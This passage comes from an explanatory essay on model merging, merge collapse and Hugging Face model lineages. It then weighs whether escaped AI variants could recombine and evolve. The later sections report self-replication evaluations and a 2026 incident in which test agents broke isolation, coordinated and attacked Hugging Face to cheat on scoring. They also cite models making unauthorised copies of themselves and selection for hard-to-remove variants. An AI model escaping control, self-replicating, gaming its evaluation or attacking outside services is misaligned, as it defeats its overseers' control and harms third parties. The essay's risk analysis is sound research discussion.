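The merged model was the best generalist, but it did not beat either specialist at its own task. In mathematics, it scored only slightly more than half as high as the mathematics parent.

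Some merges seem to outperform their best parent at a single task. Abrantes and colleagues also merged four image generators and measured how closely the generated pictures matched photographs described by Japanese captions. The merge scored 84.9 percent and its best parent 84.0. The gain is small, and the search had selected merges by this same measure. Akiba and colleagues' evolved merge averaged 70.5 on nine general tests of Japanese, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese parent, but on one test, JNLI, the score fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

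Hitit and colleagues report that merges of 12 models by task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned model in three of their four groups, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But in their figures, 75 percent of the individual models in one Qwen group score higher than the supposed best one, so this result needs checking. They apparently compared the merge with a parent that wasn't the best, so the real advantage must be smaller and may not exist in every group. In the fourth group, the merge scored below even the parent used for comparison.

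*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* found that merges of specialist language models outperformed every parent in repeated runs. It relates this to the Fisher–Muller effect, the advantage that sexual populations get from combining useful mutations that arose in different individuals. But a merge of specialists can outperform its parents overall by combining their skills, as the web-shopping example shows. So far, this overall gain is much better supported than the claim that a merged model can beat its best parent at that parent's specialty.

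### When merging fails

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured how much of each specialist model's ability survives merging. They drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and merged each group. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 percent of its original score. Only one group kept every task within 10 percent of its original score. Judging a merged model by the worst of its eight tasks is harsh, but that result matters to anyone who expects the model to do everything its parents could.

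Accuracy losses varied widely between tasks. In one set of merges based on a Qwen model, accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent with simple averaging. Accuracy at recognising whether two questions meant the same thing fell from 88.0 to 63.2 percent. Five merging methods gave exactly 63.2 percent, which suggests that the merged models gave nearly every pair the same answer.

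Conflicts between the weights themselves, which TIES tries to resolve, did little to predict these failures. A better predictor was how differently the parents represented the same input internally. Cao and colleagues give a mathematical limit for this. If the parents' representations are at most a distance Δ apart in a space of *d* dimensions, the limit on how closely a merge can match them all, as a squared distance, is

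Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

The limit applies in the worst case, when *d* + 1 parents are all equally far apart. The best compromise between two such parents is the midpoint, at a squared distance of Δ²/4 from each. With eight parents, that squared distance rises to about 0.44Δ², and with very many it approaches Δ²/2. Any averaging method that merges many incompatible specialists will therefore misrepresent at least some of them.

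These results and Hitit and colleagues' finding that merging more models helps can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A merge can be slightly better than the base on general tests and still be much worse than each specialist at its own task. *MergeBench* (2025) compared eight methods across five subject areas, and its results fall between those of the two studies. According to Hitit and colleagues, its merges kept much of the specialists' ability but did not surpass it.

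It is less clear whether failure depends on the combination of models or on the individual parent. Cao and colleagues emphasise combinations. *Will it Merge?* (2026) merged each fine-tuned model with many random partners and found that success depended mostly on the model itself. The base model's prior knowledge helped to predict success, which may be because fine-tuning on something the base has already partly learned requires only a modest change. The two findings are partly compatible, since performance on some of Cao and colleagues' tasks fell sharply under every method. Breeders similarly distinguish between a parent that gives good offspring with most partners and a pair that happens to suit each other.

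### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most public merging centers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there and traced which ones descended from which. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers treated each model's published description, including its licence, languages and intended task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs. But when two models were fine-tuned from the same parent, their descriptions were more similar to each other than to the parent's. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must often make the same kinds of change, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. This shows how people adapt and label models, but not how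 similar the models' weights are.

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of the analysis because a merged model has more than one parent, and they found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descendant. Merges are far more prominent among models that people submit for ranking. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which predicts models' scores from their ancestry, used one set of 143 models, 81 of which were merges. Rankings are a poor guide to how often merging works because, like lists of hybrid invaders, they tend to leave out failures. People can make many merges with little computing and publish only the best.

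Records of models' parentage are also incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60 percent of models on the site had no documented parent. These gaps matter for safety as well as for credit. A merged model may not keep its parents' safeguards, and both Hitit and colleagues and *Transport and Merge* warn that merging can pass on or amplify undesirable behaviour.

*modelDNA* estimates a merge's ancestry from samples of its weights. If a weight is 10 in one parent, 20 in the other and 13 in the offspring, a weighted average would need 70 percent of the first parent and 30 percent of the second. One weight could match by coincidence, so the method finds the proportions that best fit a large sample. Its developers checked the results against merges with published recipes. The method needs samples from the likely parents, so an unpublished parent would be much harder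 to identify, like the unsampled fungus in the ancestry of wheat blast.

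## Could escaped AI variants recombine into a more aggressive lineage?

In the merging experiments, people chose the parent models, ran the merge and decided whether to keep the result. For AI models to produce something like a hybrid invader, all of this would have to happen without people in charge. The argument that it could happen depends on five conditions:

1. Variants persist outside their developers' control.
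2. These variants can combine.
3. The combinations make copies of themselves, with some differences between copies.
4. The variants that spread best leave the most copies.
5. Some combination spreads better than its best parent.

Conditions 3 and 4 amount to the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to AI. A single escaped model could in principle evolve this way without combining with another. Recombination adds to the danger only if conditions 2 and 5 also hold.

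"Aggressive" here means better at spreading. As with the Africanized bees, the lineage that spreads best does not necessarily do the most harm in each encounter.

### Persisting without a developer

Open-weight models leave their developers' control as soon as someone downloads them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people can remove such models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, and the best open models are about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. But a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it. To count as invasive, it would have to keep itself running and spread without further human help.

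The institute tests parts of this ability with *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy running. On 11 of them, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

The institute nevertheless thought these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Four independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, would all succeed about 13 percent of the time. Retrying would improve the odds, but each failure could be noticed. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with copying themselves and keeping their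 access.

These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they may understate what newer ones can do. Müller and colleagues, in their July 2026 reply to Boudry, cite a 2025 paper on self-replication without explicit prompting and a 2026 paper on models that exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. The institute, by contrast, had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. They may partly disagree about what counts as spontaneous, since a model with a broad goal might copy itself as a step towards it. Either way, it is much easier for a model to copy itself in an experiment than to survive for months while people try to delete it.

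### Combining weights, or sharing files

Two escaped models fine-tuned from the same base could probably be merged, but models from different companies would be much harder to combine. A person or AI merging them would need both sets of weights and enough computing power to test the result. The evidence that merging works comes from people doing it deliberately.

There is better evidence that AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can pool what they have learned. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next.

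OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in under a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they warn that these tools are often unreliable.

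One agent gave its unfinished research to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

The agents shared information, not weights, so this was not a case of escaped models recombining. They also did not establish themselves outside OpenAI's control. Activity on the board wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12. The group had grown because OpenAI launched more agents, not because existing ones reproduced.

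Sharing files is more like the way bacteria acquire useful genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes this comparison in discussing the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that started the debate with Boudry. They suggest that a language model could work out what it needs to replicate and survive, then find and add code that provides it. That would be more like the Brazilian earworm gaining one resistance gene than like two whole genomes crossing. It also seems likelier than merging weights, because the two models would not need a common base.

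### Copying with differences

Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a lineage of identical copies can't evolve. Differences would have to come from further training, merging, or changes to a model's instructions and tools. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, AI systems could pass on traits they had acquired and improve by design, without relying on random mutations.

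The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, already does some of this. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is useful. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. The system shows that software can produce heritable variation, but not that it would do so in an escaped population.

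An escaped model could probably change its tools and instructions more easily than its weights, because further training takes much more computing power. Most early variation might therefore be in the software around the model.

### Selection for spreading

Selection favours spreading only if variants that spread better leave more copies and those copies inherit the traits that helped them spread. This can happen in software. In Tierra, an artificial environment that Müller and colleagues discuss, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and evolutionary arms races appeared without anyone selecting for them. But Tierra's programs are far simpler than language models, and researchers kept them confined.

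The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in batches launched by OpenAI, so their numbers did not depend on how well they cheated. Cheating spread because the agents communicated, not because the best cheaters had more offspring.

If selection for spreading did begin, it could act fast. A variant that made 10 percent more copies than its rivals in each round of copying would go from one in 1,000 to half the population in about 72 rounds. That would take about 72 years for an annual plant, but about ten weeks for software that copied itself once a day.

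### Beating the best parent

Self-replication requires several skills, so a merged model might do it better than either parent by combining their strengths, just as the Japanese mathematics merge outperformed its parents at its own task. The table gives invented success rates for two necessary steps, assuming the steps are independent and the merged model's rate on each is halfway between its parents' rates.

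| Model | Obtains computing power | Keeps a copy running | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Parent B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Merge of A and B | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| Newer model, not merged | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The merged model is much worse than the newer model, and it beats its parents only because they have different weaknesses. The models in the institute's tests tended to struggle with the same late steps, so merging models like these might help very little.

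The merging experiments described earlier measured skills such as mathematics, not spread, so they provide only indirect evidence on this condition.

### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Some of the main benefits of crossing don't apply to AI models. A model has only one set of weights and copies itself exactly, so its descendants don't become inbred and have no harmful recessives for a cross to mask. A lone model would not need a mate either, so crossing could not rescue it the way resident plants rescue a few sea-rockets in the simulations. Models also go out of date quickly, so a merge of last year's models may have to compete with a much better new one.

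In other ways, AI models could combine more effectively than organisms do. A program could choose parents with complementary skills, whereas a plant receives whatever pollen arrives. It could also merge a dozen models at once, try them in many proportions, test each merge without waiting for a generation to grow up, and delete the failures. A successful merge could then be copied exactly, as cloning preserves the hybrid genotype of mother of millions.

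One model can gain skills from another without merging, through shared files and tools or by training on its outputs. Training on outputs can work even across different architectures, so incompatible weights would separate two AI lineages less than incompatible chromosomes can separate two species.

However, testing merges would be slower for an escaped model than for a developer. A developer can score a merge on mathematics problems in private, but an escaped model would have to release a merge to find out how well it spreads, and a failed attempt might alert the people looking for the model.

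### The case that AI populations are evolving

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection can act on AIs before any escape, because competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. An AI can be "selfish" in his sense without selfish motives. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws heavily on his argument, counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control.

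Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a more limited claim in *Evolvable AI*. They worry that "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, could turn into "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

They argue, in a passage Boudry quotes at length, that domestication is a poor guide to AI. Farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans can control animals because they have more of it. Even if a company selects for docility, other people can copy an open-weight model and select for attack skills or filter evasion.

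Müller and colleagues also point out that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and may miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If a system escaped, incomplete attempts to remove it would favour the variants that are hardest to remove, much as herbicide favoured resistant weedy rice.

### The case that the analogy misleads

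Boudry thinks this confuses breeding with natural selection. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the Quillette version of his essay, includes the abstract of a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Thousands of people with different aims bred dogs and medieval crops, and that was still domestication. Varied preferences should also make it less likely that all AI systems develop the same drive for dominance. He adds that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control.

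In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also questions whether present models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth's deceptive markings evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. He argues that fooling a user doesn't affect whether a deployed model is copied. If developers notice deception, they train against it, so selection should make it less common.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape, through accident or malice, and be very hard to eliminate. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

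Boudry seems right that people still largely determine which models get copied, but his reassurance about what those models will do is less convincing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident joined an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned tasks, without thousands of generations of natural selection. The comparison with computer viruses is also imperfect, because human programmers write most new viruses, while a capable escaped model might write its own improvements.

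### What to regulate

Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control, which would be hard to achieve for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Boudry objects to their general appeal to precaution because restricting a technology also has downsides, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

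Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't easily apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how readily a whole agentic system could evolve, not just what its model can do. An assessment limited to weights would have missed the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators could also check for the danger specific to recombination by comparing each merged model with its best parent on replication tasks in a sealed environment.
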